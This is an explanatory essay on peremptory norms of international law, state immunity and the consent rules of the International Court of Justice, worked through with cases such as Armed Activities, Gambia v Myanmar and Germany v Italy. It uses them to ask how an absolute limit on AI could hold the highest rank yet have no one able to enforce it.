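# Peremptory Norms Without Remedies: State Immunity, Limits of Jurisdiction, and the Enforcement of Absolute Limits on AI

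## Supreme norms and what it takes to enforce them

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens* (Latin for "compelling law"), is a rule of general international law that states cannot contract out of. Two states can set aside most rules of international law between themselves by agreement, for example to waive tariffs or share a river. But an agreement to trade in slaves would not release them from the prohibition of slavery. The prohibitions of genocide and torture are also peremptory.

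State immunity is an older, lower-ranking rule that gives a state the right not to be sued in the courts of another state. Peremptory norms and state immunity are both at issue when someone whom a foreign state has tortured or enslaved asks a court at home for compensation. The court will usually dismiss the claim, even though the state has broken a norm of the highest rank. The reasons matter for proposals to put absolute limits on AI, meaning prohibitions that nobody may weigh against benefits, however large. Such a limit could also have supreme rank but no one able to enforce it.

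### Definition and examples

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, governs how states make and end treaties. Article 53 defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as a norm from which states may not derogate and which only a later norm of the same character can modify. To derogate from a norm is to set up a special rule that departs from it. Article 53 also makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. Under Article 64, when a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates.

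Neither article names any peremptory norms. During the negotiations in 1968, the French delegate complained that the draft did not indicate how a rule becomes peremptory, and the Norwegian delegate objected that it provided no effective means of settling the resulting disputes. The fullest answer to the French complaint is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentaries. The Commission is a UN body of independent legal experts that codifies international law and proposes ways to develop it.

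The test for a peremptory norm has two steps. The norm must belong to general international law, usually as customary international law, which is unwritten law formed by general state practice that states accept as legally required. States must then separately accept that nobody may derogate from the norm. Acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough. A state can escape an ordinary customary rule by persistently objecting while the rule is forming, but it cannot escape a peremptory norm this way. The views of other actors may provide context but do not count towards acceptance.

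The Commission annexed eight examples:

- the prohibition of aggression;
- the prohibition of genocide;
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict;
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the prohibition of slavery;
- the prohibition of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

This list has less authority than it appears to. The Commission says it did not apply its test to any of the eight norms. It collected norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work, kept the old wording and did not try to define their scope. It also left out some earlier candidates, including the prohibition of piracy and a ban on massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas, which it had put forward in 1976. These doubts make no practical difference to the prohibitions of slavery, genocide and torture,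 but they would matter a good deal to anyone proposing a ninth norm.

### Legal effects

Peremptory status mostly affects other rules. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded is entirely void, including any clauses that do not themselves conflict with it. A customary rule that would conflict with such a norm never comes into existence, even if states practise it and believe it to be law. A state's unilateral promise or an international organisation's resolution creates no obligation if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. If another rule only appears to conflict, courts and governments should interpret it consistently with the peremptory norm as far as its meaning allows.

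A state that breaks a peremptory norm also cannot rely on the excuses, such as necessity, that the law of state responsibility recognises for ordinary breaches.

Peremptory status also widens the circle of states that may complain about a breach. Normally a state owes its obligations to particular other states, so if it breaks a fishing treaty, only the other parties have a grievance. A state owes an obligation *erga omnes* ("towards all") to the international community as a whole, which gives every state a legal interest in its observance. All peremptory norms create obligations of this kind, but so do some rules without peremptory rank, such as those protecting the environment of the deep seabed. Any state may therefore invoke another's responsibility for breaching a peremptory norm. An injured state can claim every form of reparation. Other states can demand that the breach stop and not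 recur, and that the wrongdoer compensate those it has harmed, but they can claim nothing for themselves.

A serious breach, which the Commission defines as a gross or systematic failure to fulfil the obligation, creates further duties for other states. They must cooperate through lawful means to end the breach, and they must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, the UN Security Council called on all states to withhold recognition. For humane reasons, foreign governments should still accept records of births, deaths and marriages from the territory concerned. The Commission regards non-recognition as the less onerous duty because a state can fulfil it by doing nothing.

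All these rights and duties belong to states and international organisations. None of the 23 conclusions gives an injured person a right to sue. Reparation to individuals for gross human rights violations was a separate topic, and in November 2023 it was still on the Commission's long-term list of possible projects, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2023).

The International Law Commission deliberately said little about courts. Its premise was that a state does not give the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, jurisdiction merely by invoking a peremptory norm against another rule. For such disputes it recommended written notice, a period for objections, and negotiation, all worded as advice. It did not address immunity before national courts. Its commentary explains that any effect on immunity would come from particular norms, such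 as the prohibition of genocide, whereas the conclusions cover only the effects that all peremptory norms share. This reasoning is coherent, and it also let the Commission avoid a very contentious subject.

Even so, governments received the conclusions coolly. The Commission had asked the General Assembly to annex them to a resolution and commend them to states. The Assembly put the matter off for a year, and in the UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023) it merely took note of them and of the range of comments from governments. The UK Mission to the UN, in its *Explanation of Position* (2023), called the topic divisive and said that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice". The international lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, regards most of them as obvious restatements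 of the Commission's earlier codifications. These assessments are compatible because the conclusions draw on different sources. The definition of a peremptory norm and the rule that conflicting treaties are void come from the Vienna Convention, so the Commission could safely repeat them. Where it went beyond treaties, for example to the resolutions of international organisations, it had to rely more on its own reading of practice.

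### Rank, responsibility and compulsion

People who argue about peremptory norms often treat three separate questions as one: which rule prevails, who is responsible for a breach, and who may adjudicate and compel compliance.

If two governments sign a treaty under which one will supply the other with convicts to work as slaves, the treaty is void because the prohibition of slavery prevails over it, but this does not in itself free anyone. If the receiving state puts the convicts to work, it is responsible for a breach and must stop and make reparation. Whether any judge can order it to do so depends on a separate set of rules about which courts may hear which claims against whom.

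Peremptory status decides which rule prevails when rules conflict. In the law of state responsibility, it also removes excuses for a breach and lets more states complain. It does not, on its face, create a court or open an existing one to claims. Some lawyers argue that a norm cannot be supreme if a lesser rule can block its enforcement, and Italy made an argument of this kind before the International Court of Justice in the case that Germany won in 2012. The definition in Article 53 does not contain this claim about what supremacy ought to imply, so the claim needs an argument of its own.

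### State immunity

The International Court of Justice, in *Germany v Italy* (2012), derived state immunity from the sovereign equality of states, a principle set out in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter. The reasoning follows an old maxim that equals have no authority over one another. If Norway's judges could summon Brazil, examine its conduct and order it to pay, Brazil would in that respect be under Norway's authority. A practical argument for immunity is that private lawsuits can damage relations between two countries at moments that neither government chose. Immunity applies only in foreign courts, so a state's own courts can still hear claims against it if its law allows them. A state can also waive its immunity.

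In 1966 the Commission mentioned the equality of states itself when it discussed possible peremptory norms. Immunity can hardly be a peremptory norm, since states readily set it aside by treaty and limit it by statute.

For much of the nineteenth century, courts held that a foreign state could not be sued without its consent in any kind of case. This absolute immunity became hard to defend once governments ran railways and merchant fleets. A trader who sold coal to a state railway could go unpaid and be unable to sue abroad, while the railway's private competitors had to honour their contracts. Belgian and Italian courts were among the first to distinguish a state's commercial acts from its sovereign ones. The US State Department adopted the distinction in 1952, and Congress put it into a statute in 1976. China kept absolute immunity until a new law took effect in January 2024. A 2004 UN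 convention would harmonise the rules, but it needs 30 parties to enter into force and had 25 in September 2026, so customary law and national statutes still govern most cases.

State immunity now covers a state's sovereign acts (*acta jure imperii*), which it performs in the exercise of public power, but not its commercial acts, which any private person could perform. United States courts classify an act by its nature and disregard its purpose. If an army orders boots for a war, the order is still a commercial purchase, and the bootmaker can sue for the price.

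The distinction depends on the kind of power a state used, not how badly it behaved. Policing, detention and military operations are the standard examples of sovereign acts, and they are also the usual settings for torture and forced labour. The rule, which lawyers refined to help unpaid suppliers, therefore does little for people abused by foreign soldiers. Many statutes add an exception for death or injury inside the forum state (the state whose courts are asked to hear the claim), but it does not cover what a foreign government does on its own soil.

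Immunity from execution separately protects a state's property abroad from seizure to satisfy a judgment. A state normally keeps this immunity even if it has lost or waived its immunity from suit. The 2012 case involved both immunities. According to the International Crimes Database's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State*, the Court found that the Italian judgments against Germany were unlawful, and so was a charge that Greek claimants had obtained over Villa Vigoni, a German property in Italy.

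### The conditions of enforcement

Before a court can compel a state to answer for a breach, four things have to be in place. No treaty contains this checklist, which simply gathers the obstacles that claimants meet:

1. a forum with jurisdiction over the dispute;
2. a claimant entitled to sue there;
3. a defendant without immunity;
4. an order that someone can execute.

An enforcement gap exists when a norm binds a state but at least one of these conditions is missing, even if the state admits breaking the norm. The checklist covers only compulsion by courts. States also obey rules out of habit or self-interest, and they sometimes pay compensation because another government bargained for it.

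In an invented case, Tomas, a welder from Norland, is working in the neighbouring state of Vessia when its army detains him and keeps him as a slave in a shell factory for two years. He escapes and goes home. Vessia later admits everything and apologises, but pays nothing, and Tomas sues it in Norland.

His case on the substance is about as strong as it could be. The prohibition of slavery bound Vessia, no treaty or custom could have authorised what it did, and a plea of wartime necessity would fail, so Vessia is responsible.

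The court in Norland still needs a rule in its national law that lets it hear a claim about events abroad. In some countries the case would fail at this point, since the factory, the guards and the records are all in Vessia. In this example, Norland's law accepts the claimant's residence as a sufficient link. Tomas also needs a right to sue, and Norland's civil law gives him one for wrongful detention. He would have none at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. Norland could pursue his claim as an injured state, and any other state could at least call on Vessia to compensate him. But Norland's government is reluctant to act because it is negotiating a gas pipeline with Vessia.

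Then Vessia pleads immunity. Because its soldiers held Tomas using state power, the detention counts as a sovereign act, and the judge dismisses the claim without deciding whether it was slavery. If a Vessian state company had hired Tomas to repair its trucks in Norland and withheld his wages, he could probably have sued for the money. Officials also have immunities, which could block a suit against the factory's commander. Functional immunity covers acts done on behalf of the state, and a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister also has complete personal immunity from foreign courts.

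Suppose Norland's parliament then abolishes immunity for claims of slavery. Tomas sues again and wins, but Vessia ignores the judgment. Vessia owns an embassy, the embassy's bank account and a warehouse of fertiliser in Norland. The bailiffs cannot seize the embassy or the account, because they serve public functions, but they can seize the fertiliser, because Vessia holds it for trade. If Vessia ships the fertiliser home first, Tomas's judgment is still valid, but Vessia has no property left in Norland that the bailiffs can seize.

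## Why supreme rank does not give the International Court jurisdiction

Tomas, the welder in the invented case, could not sue Vessia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because only states can be parties there. His own state, Norland, could sue on his behalf, and state immunity would not stop the claim, because the ICJ is not another state's court. But Norland would have to show that Vessia had consented to the ICJ's jurisdiction, and Vessia's breach of a peremptory norm would not count as consent.

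### How states consent

Every member of the United Nations is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers. This alone does not allow the Court to judge a member's disputes. A state has to consent separately, which it can do in four ways:

- **Special agreement.** Two states jointly refer an existing dispute, often about a border.
- **Treaty clause.** A treaty provides that its parties may bring disputes about it to the Court. Lawyers call this a compromissory clause.
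- **Declaration.** Under Article 36(2) of the Statute, a state accepts jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any other state that has made the same kind of declaration.
- **Consent after filing.** One state files a case without any basis for jurisdiction, and the other agrees to answer it.

Fewer than half of UN members have a declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and many of those declarations contain exceptions. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one. Cases about peremptory norms therefore often depend on a treaty clause. The best known is Article IX of the Genocide Convention of 1948, which lets any party bring a dispute about the Convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment, including whether a state is responsible for genocide.

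A treaty's jurisdiction clause covers only disputes about that treaty. Under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, the Court can decide whether a massacre was genocide, but not whether it was a war crime or a crime against humanity. No comparable general treaty on crimes against humanity is in force, although their prohibition is also peremptory. A government that wants to sue over a massacre therefore has a reason to call it genocide, even though genocide is harder to prove because it requires an intent to destroy a group.

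### Claims that turn on an absent state's conduct

Even when both parties have consented, the Court declines to decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a third state that has not consented. Lawyers call this the Monetary Gold rule, after a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. The gold belonged to the National Bank of Albania, and after the war France, the United Kingdom and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Italy sued all three for the gold, arguing that Albania owed it compensation for nationalising the bank. The Court could not assess this argument without deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to its jurisdiction, so the Court declined to rule on Italy's claim.

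A case about East Timor tested the rule against an obligation *erga omnes*, one owed to the whole international community. Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia about the resources of the continental shelf between Australia and East Timor. Portugal, which some UN resolutions still named as the territory's administering power, sued Australia. Portugal and Australia had made declarations under Article 36(2), but Indonesia had not.

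Portugal tried to keep Indonesia out of the argument by complaining only about Australia's conduct in making the treaty. The ICJ (1995) replied that it could not judge that conduct without deciding whether Indonesia had the power to make treaties for East Timor. That depended on whether Indonesia had lawfully entered and remained in the territory.

Portugal also argued that the duty to respect the East Timorese people's right of self-determination was owed to all states, so Australia had to respect that right whatever Indonesia did. The Court called Portugal's description of the right "irreproachable", but it treated who is owed an obligation as a separate question from whether a state has agreed to be judged.

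Finally, Portugal argued that UN bodies had already settled the territory's status, so the Court could take it as given. The Court disagreed because the UN resolutions referred to Portugal as the administering power but did not oblige other states to deal only with Portugal. It dismissed the case by 14 votes to 2.

The Monetary Gold rule applies when the Court would first have to make a finding about an absent state, not whenever a judgment might embarrass one. In 1992 the Court agreed to hear Nauru's claim against Australia over phosphate mining, although New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered the island together with Australia. A ruling might have affected those two states, but the Court did not need to decide their responsibility first. In East Timor, by contrast, the Court explained that it could not make a finding about Australia without first making one about Indonesia.

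The rule has a reasonable justification, since the Court could otherwise declare a state an aggressor without hearing from it. But a judgment binds only the parties, and a state accused of helping another commit an atrocity may escape judgment, even if it has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, because the main wrongdoer is not before the Court.

This problem has arisen again in *Nicaragua v. Germany*. Nicaragua accuses Germany of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza through its support for Israel (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026). Israel is not a party to the case. Germany has raised preliminary objections, which are reasons for ending a case before the judges reach its substance. The hearings on them opened on 7 September 2026 and ended on 10 September (McIntyre, *Schrödinger's Breach*, 2026). The Court appears not to have ruled by early December.

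Germany disputes, among other things, that a legal dispute existed and that its Article 36(2) declaration reaches far enough back in time. Matthias Goldmann (2026), in *Empty Promises*, finds most of Germany's objections unconvincing, except possibly the one based on the Monetary Gold principle. That objection concerns admissibility, as Longobardo (2026) explains in *The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections*, so it could succeed even if Nicaragua and Germany have both consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

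The objection is serious. To find that Germany helped Israel commit genocide, the Court would first have to find that Israel committed it. Nicaragua could not avoid this by arguing that Germany failed to prevent genocide. That duty arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, but the Court held in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia that a state breaches it only if genocide then takes place. Claims under the laws of war may do better if the judges can assess them by what Germany knew about the risks of its exports. A finding against Israel in the separate genocide case that South Africa brought in 2023 could also help Nicaragua, because the Court could then build on its own earlier decision, as it could not in Portugal's case.

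### Reservations to the Genocide Convention

A state that joins a treaty can sometimes exclude one of its provisions by making a reservation. Rwanda did this with Article IX when it joined the Genocide Convention in 1975. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Rwanda over the war in the eastern Congo. According to Judge Koroma's dissent in *Armed Activities* (2006), the DRC accused Rwandan forces and their local allies of acts of genocide against 3.5 million Congolese.

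The prohibition's peremptory rank could have helped the DRC either by giving the Court jurisdiction directly or by cancelling the reservation, so that Article IX applied. The majority in the ICJ's *Armed Activities* (2006) rejected both arguments.

The Court rejected the direct argument by extending to peremptory norms what it had said about obligations *erga omnes* in the East Timor case. It accepted that the prohibition of genocide is "assuredly" peremptory, and so expressly recognised a peremptory norm for the first time. But it held that a dispute about such a norm does not by itself create jurisdiction, which under the Statute always depends on consent.

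The DRC argued that Rwanda's reservation was void because it kept the Court from safeguarding peremptory norms. The Court answered that no peremptory norm requires a state to accept its jurisdiction over genocide disputes. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention invalidates only what conflicts with a peremptory norm. Rwanda's reservation excluded only one method of settling disputes about genocide and did not permit genocide itself. The DRC would have needed a peremptory norm requiring states to submit disputes to judges, and states have never accepted one.

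The DRC also relied on Article 66 of the Vienna Convention. The negotiators eventually answered Norway's complaint with this article, which lets a party take a dispute about Article 53 or 64 to the ICJ. The DRC reasoned that a reservation is part of a treaty, so a dispute about whether it conflicts with a peremptory norm must fall under Article 66. But the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them. It entered into force between the DRC and Rwanda only in 1980, and the Genocide Convention dates from 1948. The Court added that Article 66 is not customary law, so it did not apply independently of the treaty.

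The argument from Article 66 would probably have achieved little anyway. As Rwanda pointed out, the article could at most have let the judges decide whether the reservation was valid, which they were already doing.

Finally, the DRC argued that Rwanda had withdrawn the reservation. Rwanda's justice minister had told the UN Commission on Human Rights that past reservations would "shortly be withdrawn". The Court found this too vague because the minister had not mentioned Article IX or given a date. By 15 votes to 2, it held that it had no jurisdiction. Rwanda withdrew the reservation in 2008, two years after the judgment.

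The DRC's best argument did not depend on rank. The law of treaties prohibits reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and the DRC argued that letting states escape scrutiny defeats the purpose of a treaty against genocide. The majority disagreed because the reservation left the duty not to commit genocide intact.

Five judges who voted with the majority considered it "a matter for serious concern" that states could still choose whether to let the Court judge claims of genocide against them (Higgins, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2006, *Joint Separate Opinion by Judges Higgins, Kooijmans, Elaraby, Owada and Simma*). They pointed out that some procedural provisions are essential to a treaty. For example, a state that accepted a human rights treaty but refused to submit the reports on which all monitoring depends might well defeat the treaty's purpose. The Genocide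 Convention has no monitoring committee, so the parties have to monitor each other, and Article IX is how one party can bring another before a court. The five judges wanted the Court to reconsider the question.

They also gave the main reasons against their own suggestion. The Convention would not collapse if some states rejected Article IX, because it also obliges states to punish offenders in their own courts. When the Court first advised in 1951 that the Convention allows reservations, it knew that the disputed ones concerned Article IX. States could have made the Court's jurisdiction compulsory, as European states later did for the European Court of Human Rights.

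If a state's reservation were invalid, the Court would also have to decide whether the state was still a party to the Convention. If it was not, the Convention would lose a member. If it remained a party without its reservation, the Court would be judging a state that had expressly refused its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the second result under its own convention, but the ICJ would find it hard to reconcile with its insistence on consent.

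The question arose again in March 2025, when Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sudan accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur. It asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect rights until the final judgment. The UAE had joined the Genocide Convention in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX.

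In the ICJ's *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), Sudan argued that the UAE's reservation was too vague to exclude the Court's jurisdiction. The reservation repeated most of Article IX but left out the phrase about a state's responsibility for genocide, so the UAE might have meant to leave such claims with the Court. The judges replied that disputes about "interpretation, application or fulfilment" already include disputes about responsibility. They also repeated the 2006 reasoning on object and purpose almost word for word. Sudan could not rely on consent after filing either, because the UAE had expressly refused it.

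On 5 May 2025, the Court rejected the request for provisional measures by 14 votes to 2, with Judge Yusuf and Judge *ad hoc* Simma against. (A party may choose a judge *ad hoc* for a single case when no judge of its nationality is on the Court.) The Court also removed the case from its list, but by only 9 votes to 7. Judges Bhandari, Charlesworth, Gómez Robledo, Cleveland and Tladi joined Yusuf and Simma in the minority. Yusuf wrote his own dissent, and the other six signed a joint partly dissenting opinion.

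The second vote ended the case two months after Sudan had filed it. In 2002 the Court had refused the DRC's request for provisional measures but kept the case on its list, so the DRC could at least argue about jurisdiction at a separate stage. *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List* (Shrivastava, 2025) says that many observers thought the lack of jurisdiction predictable, and it concentrates on the closer second vote. Five of the seven judges in the minority had agreed that the Court could not order provisional measures, so the vote was not a 9 to 7 split over whether the reservation was valid. Simma had also been one of the five judges who asked the Court in 2006 to reconsider its position, which it had not changed nineteen years later.

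In both cases the Court stressed that refusing to hear a claim does not decide whether the claim is true. States must obey the Genocide Convention whether or not they have accepted Article IX, and they remain responsible if they break it.

### Suing for a common interest

The case law has developed further on standing, which is whether the claimant has a sufficient legal interest in the dispute, than on consent, which determines whether the Court has power over the defendant. In 1966 the Court dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's challenge to South Africa's imposition of apartheid in what is now Namibia, because the two states had no legal right of their own at stake.

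The Court took a very different view in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of mass torture, had lived in Senegal since 1990. The Convention against Torture requires a state to prosecute any suspected torturer found on its territory whom it does not extradite. Senegal had done neither, despite Belgium's requests for extradition.

The Court held that all parties to the Convention have a common interest in compliance with these duties. Each party owes them to every other party, which makes them obligations *erga omnes partes* ("towards all the parties"). Any party, including Belgium, can therefore sue over a breach without showing special injury. The Court found that Senegal had breached the Convention and had to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré.

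The Gambia used the same principle when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the army's "clearance operations" of 2016 and 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The operations had not harmed The Gambia, which is in West Africa. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, this was the first case that a non-injured state had brought under the Genocide Convention.

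Myanmar raised four objections. It argued that The Gambia was really acting for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot sue at the Court because it is an international organisation. It denied that the two countries had a dispute, and it relied on its reservation to Article VIII, the provision that allows parties to call on UN bodies to act against genocide. The most relevant objection here was that The Gambia lacked standing because Bangladesh, which had received most of the refugees, was the state with a grievance. But Bangladesh had made a reservation to Article IX, so Myanmar's argument would have left the claim without an obvious claimant.

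In *Gambie c. Myanmar* (2022), the ICJ rejected all four objections and affirmed jurisdiction by 15 votes to 1. It held that the effects on Bangladesh did not take away other parties' right to assert the common interest, so it did not need to consider Bangladesh's reservation.

The Court held hearings on the merits in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 it found, by 9 votes to 6, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya (EJIL:Talk!, *Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). This was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Becker and Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). In 2007 it had found Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica. The 2026 judgment also orders reparations.

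This greatly changes who can bring a case, but it does not weaken the requirement of consent. The Gambia needed a common interest to have standing, and it also needed Article IX, which Myanmar had accepted without a reservation. If Myanmar had made the same reservation as the UAE, the case would have ended as Sudan's did, with no court examining the evidence, even though The Gambia's interest in preventing genocide would have been just as strong.

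The same limit applied to Belgium's additional claim that Senegal breached customary law by not prosecuting Habré for crimes against humanity and other offences. The Court declined to hear that claim because the two states had no dispute about it when Belgium filed its case.

### After a judgment

A judgment of the ICJ binds the parties, but the Court has no officers to enforce it. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state fails to comply, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment if it considers this necessary. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

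A permanent member can even veto enforcement against itself. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, mainly those on peaceful settlement, but on the usual reading this does not apply to votes on enforcing judgments. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed compensation. In July and again in October, eleven Council members voted for a resolution calling for compliance, and the United States vetoed it both times. The United States had also ended its Article 36(2) declaration, so Nicaragua could not have brought the case again on that basis. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a new government, before the Court had fixed an amount.

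Some states comply without any action by the Council. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which convicted Habré in 2016. Other states take decades. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay the United Kingdom for damage to British warships in the Corfu Channel, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The British claim to the gold from Rome was an attempt to collect this debt.

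Myanmar may be slow to comply too. Its government called the genocide ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, regards the reparations order as unprecedented for survivors of genocide but warns that it may not lead to meaningful redress. If Myanmar does not comply, The Gambia, not the Rohingya, has the right to go to the Security Council. China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar's human rights record in 2007, and either could veto another.

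## Germany v. Italy: the dispute and the arguments that did not turn on rank

The Rohingya needed another state to bring their case to the International Court of Justice, but Italian victims of German war crimes sued Germany themselves in Italian courts, and some won. Germany then took Italy to the International Court for allowing the lawsuits.

### The crimes and the compensation

Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940 as Germany's ally. It surrendered to the Allies in September 1943 and declared war on Germany a month later, while German forces still occupied much of the country. Some of the later claimants were relatives of civilians those forces killed in reprisals. On 29 June 1944, soldiers of one German division killed 203 hostages in Civitella and two nearby villages because resistance fighters had killed four Germans a few days earlier. Other claimants were civilians Germany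 had deported as forced labourers. One of them, Luigi Ferrini, was arrested in August 1944 and spent the last months of the war in a German munitions factory.

Germany also captured several hundred thousand Italian soldiers. It denied most of them prisoner-of-war status and made them work too. Historians and lawyers call these men the Italian military internees.

After the war, governments dealt with compensation mainly among themselves. In its 1947 Peace Treaty with the Allies, Italy waived, for itself and its citizens, almost all claims against Germany outstanding at the end of the war. West Germany passed a compensation law in 1953, but it required applicants to live in Germany or, after an amendment, to have been refugees in October 1953. Many Italian applicants met neither condition.

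Germany and Italy made two agreements in 1961. Under the first, Germany paid Italy to settle economic questions, and Italy declared all wartime claims settled, including those of its citizens, and promised to indemnify Germany if Italians sued anyway. Under the second, Germany paid 40 million Deutschmarks for Italians whom the Nazis had persecuted because of their race, faith or ideology. That wording did not obviously cover people whom Germany had deported for forced labour.

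In 2000 Germany set up a foundation to pay former forced labourers. The law excluded most prisoners of war, on the ground that international law allows a captor to put them to work. Thousands of Italian military internees applied. The Nazi government had denied them the protection of prisoner-of-war status, but the German authorities decided in 2001 that it had never had the power to take that status away. The internees had therefore legally been prisoners of war all along, and nearly all of them got nothing. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion in 2004, and in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights declared a complaint by a group of internees inadmissible.

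### Distomo, Margellos and Ferrini

The first successful lawsuit came from Greece. On 10 June 1944 German troops killed more than two hundred civilians in the village of Distomo (Krajewski and Singer 2012, *Should Judges be Front-Runners?*). Relatives sued Germany in 1995. Two years later a court in Livadia, ruling in Germany's absence, awarded them damages, which *State Immunity Against Claims Arising from War Crimes* puts at $30 million.

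The Greek Supreme Court dismissed Germany's appeal in May 2000. It held that customary law lets a court hear claims about injuries that a foreign state's agents inflict on the forum state's territory, even through sovereign acts. It applied this exception to wartime crimes against particular people who had no connection with military operations. But Greek law requires the justice minister's permission to enforce a judgment against a foreign state, and the minister did not give it.

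A second group of Greek claimants sued over German acts in the village of Lidoriki. Their case, *Margellos*, went to the Special Supreme Court, which settles disputes in Greece about the content of general international law. In September 2002 the court held, by 6 votes to 5, that no generally accepted rule allowed such claims over the acts of foreign armed forces. Greek courts must follow *Margellos* unless they find that customary law has changed since. The Distomo judgment remained valid, but its reasoning no longer represented Greek law.

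Ferrini sued Germany in Arezzo in 1998. Two courts dismissed his claim because of state immunity. On 11 March 2004 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases, reversed them and held that immunity does not apply when the act is an international crime. It also gave some weight to where the deportation had begun, which was in Italy. The court in Arezzo then rejected his claim again, this time because it considered the claim too late. Ferrini won damages on appeal in February 2011.

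Twelve other claimants sued in Turin a month after the 2004 ruling, and the Court of Cassation confirmed its position in several cases in 2008. One was the criminal case of Max Josef Milde, a German soldier. An Italian military court had convicted him over the Civitella massacre and ordered him and Germany jointly to pay the victims' families. Italian courts also declared the Distomo claimants' Greek judgment enforceable, and the claimants registered a charge over Villa Vigoni.

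### What the Court could decide

Germany filed its case on 23 December 2008. A month earlier, it had acknowledged the victims' "untold suffering" in a joint declaration with Italy, and it accepted before the Court that the acts were unlawful. Because nobody disputed the crimes or Germany's responsibility for them, the case is an unusually clear test of immunity.

Both states had consented to the Court's jurisdiction in a 1957 European treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The treaty took effect between them in April 1961 and does not cover disputes about earlier facts. Germany's complaint concerned Italian decisions from 2004 onwards, so the treaty covered it. The Court dismissed Italy's counterclaim for reparation in 2010 because it concerned events of 1943 to 1945. The judges could therefore decide whether Italy had wronged Germany by hearing the victims' claims, but they could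 not order Germany to compensate the victims. They could still consider whether a state loses its immunity if it fails to pay compensation.

No treaty on immunity bound both countries, so the question of immunity depended on customary law. According to the 2012 judgment, the best evidence of that law was national court decisions, national statutes, states' claims of immunity, and governments' statements during the drafting of the UN convention on immunity.

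Italy won the preliminary question of which law applied. Germany wanted the Court to apply the law of immunity as it stood in 1943–1945, when immunity was broader, but the Court applied the law at the time of the Italian proceedings because Germany was complaining about those proceedings. Italy conceded, however, that the German acts were sovereign acts despite being criminal, and that states generally have immunity for such acts. It therefore had to show that an exception existed.

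### The territorial tort exception (paragraphs 62–79)

Italy first relied on the territorial tort exception, which many statutes make for death or injury inside the forum state. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone by careless driving. Italy argued that the exception had become customary law and covered sovereign acts. This argument could help the families from Civitella, but Italy acknowledged that it could not help soldiers whom Germany had captured outside Italy.

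Italy's argument from the territorial tort exception had good support in treaties and national statutes. The European Convention on State Immunity of 1972 and the UN convention of 2004 both contain the exception, as do nine of the ten national immunity statutes that the parties cited, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Argentina. Only Pakistan's lacks it. None of the nine expressly limits the exception to commercial or private acts.

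The Court considered only the acts of armed forces, and of state bodies working with them, during an armed conflict, and did not rule on sovereign acts in general. The two conventions gave Italy little support on that question. Article 31 of the European Convention does not affect any immunity a state has for its armed forces abroad. The UN convention has no such clause, but the International Law Commission's commentary excludes armed conflicts from the exception. The chairman of the drafting committee also told the General Assembly's legal committee that the convention did not cover military activities, and no state contradicted him.

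The British and Singaporean statutes exclude foreign armed forces. The other seven have no general exclusion, but no court had applied one of them to a foreign army in an armed conflict. The Court gave more weight to judgments about the Second World War. The highest courts of France, Poland and Slovenia had granted Germany immunity, as had lower courts in Belgium, Serbia and Brazil. Only Italian courts and the Greek Supreme Court had refused it, and the Court counted Greece as supporting immunity because of *Margellos* and the Greek minister's refusal to allow enforcement. The Court concluded that customary law still required immunity for the wartime acts of armed forces, even on the forum state's territory.

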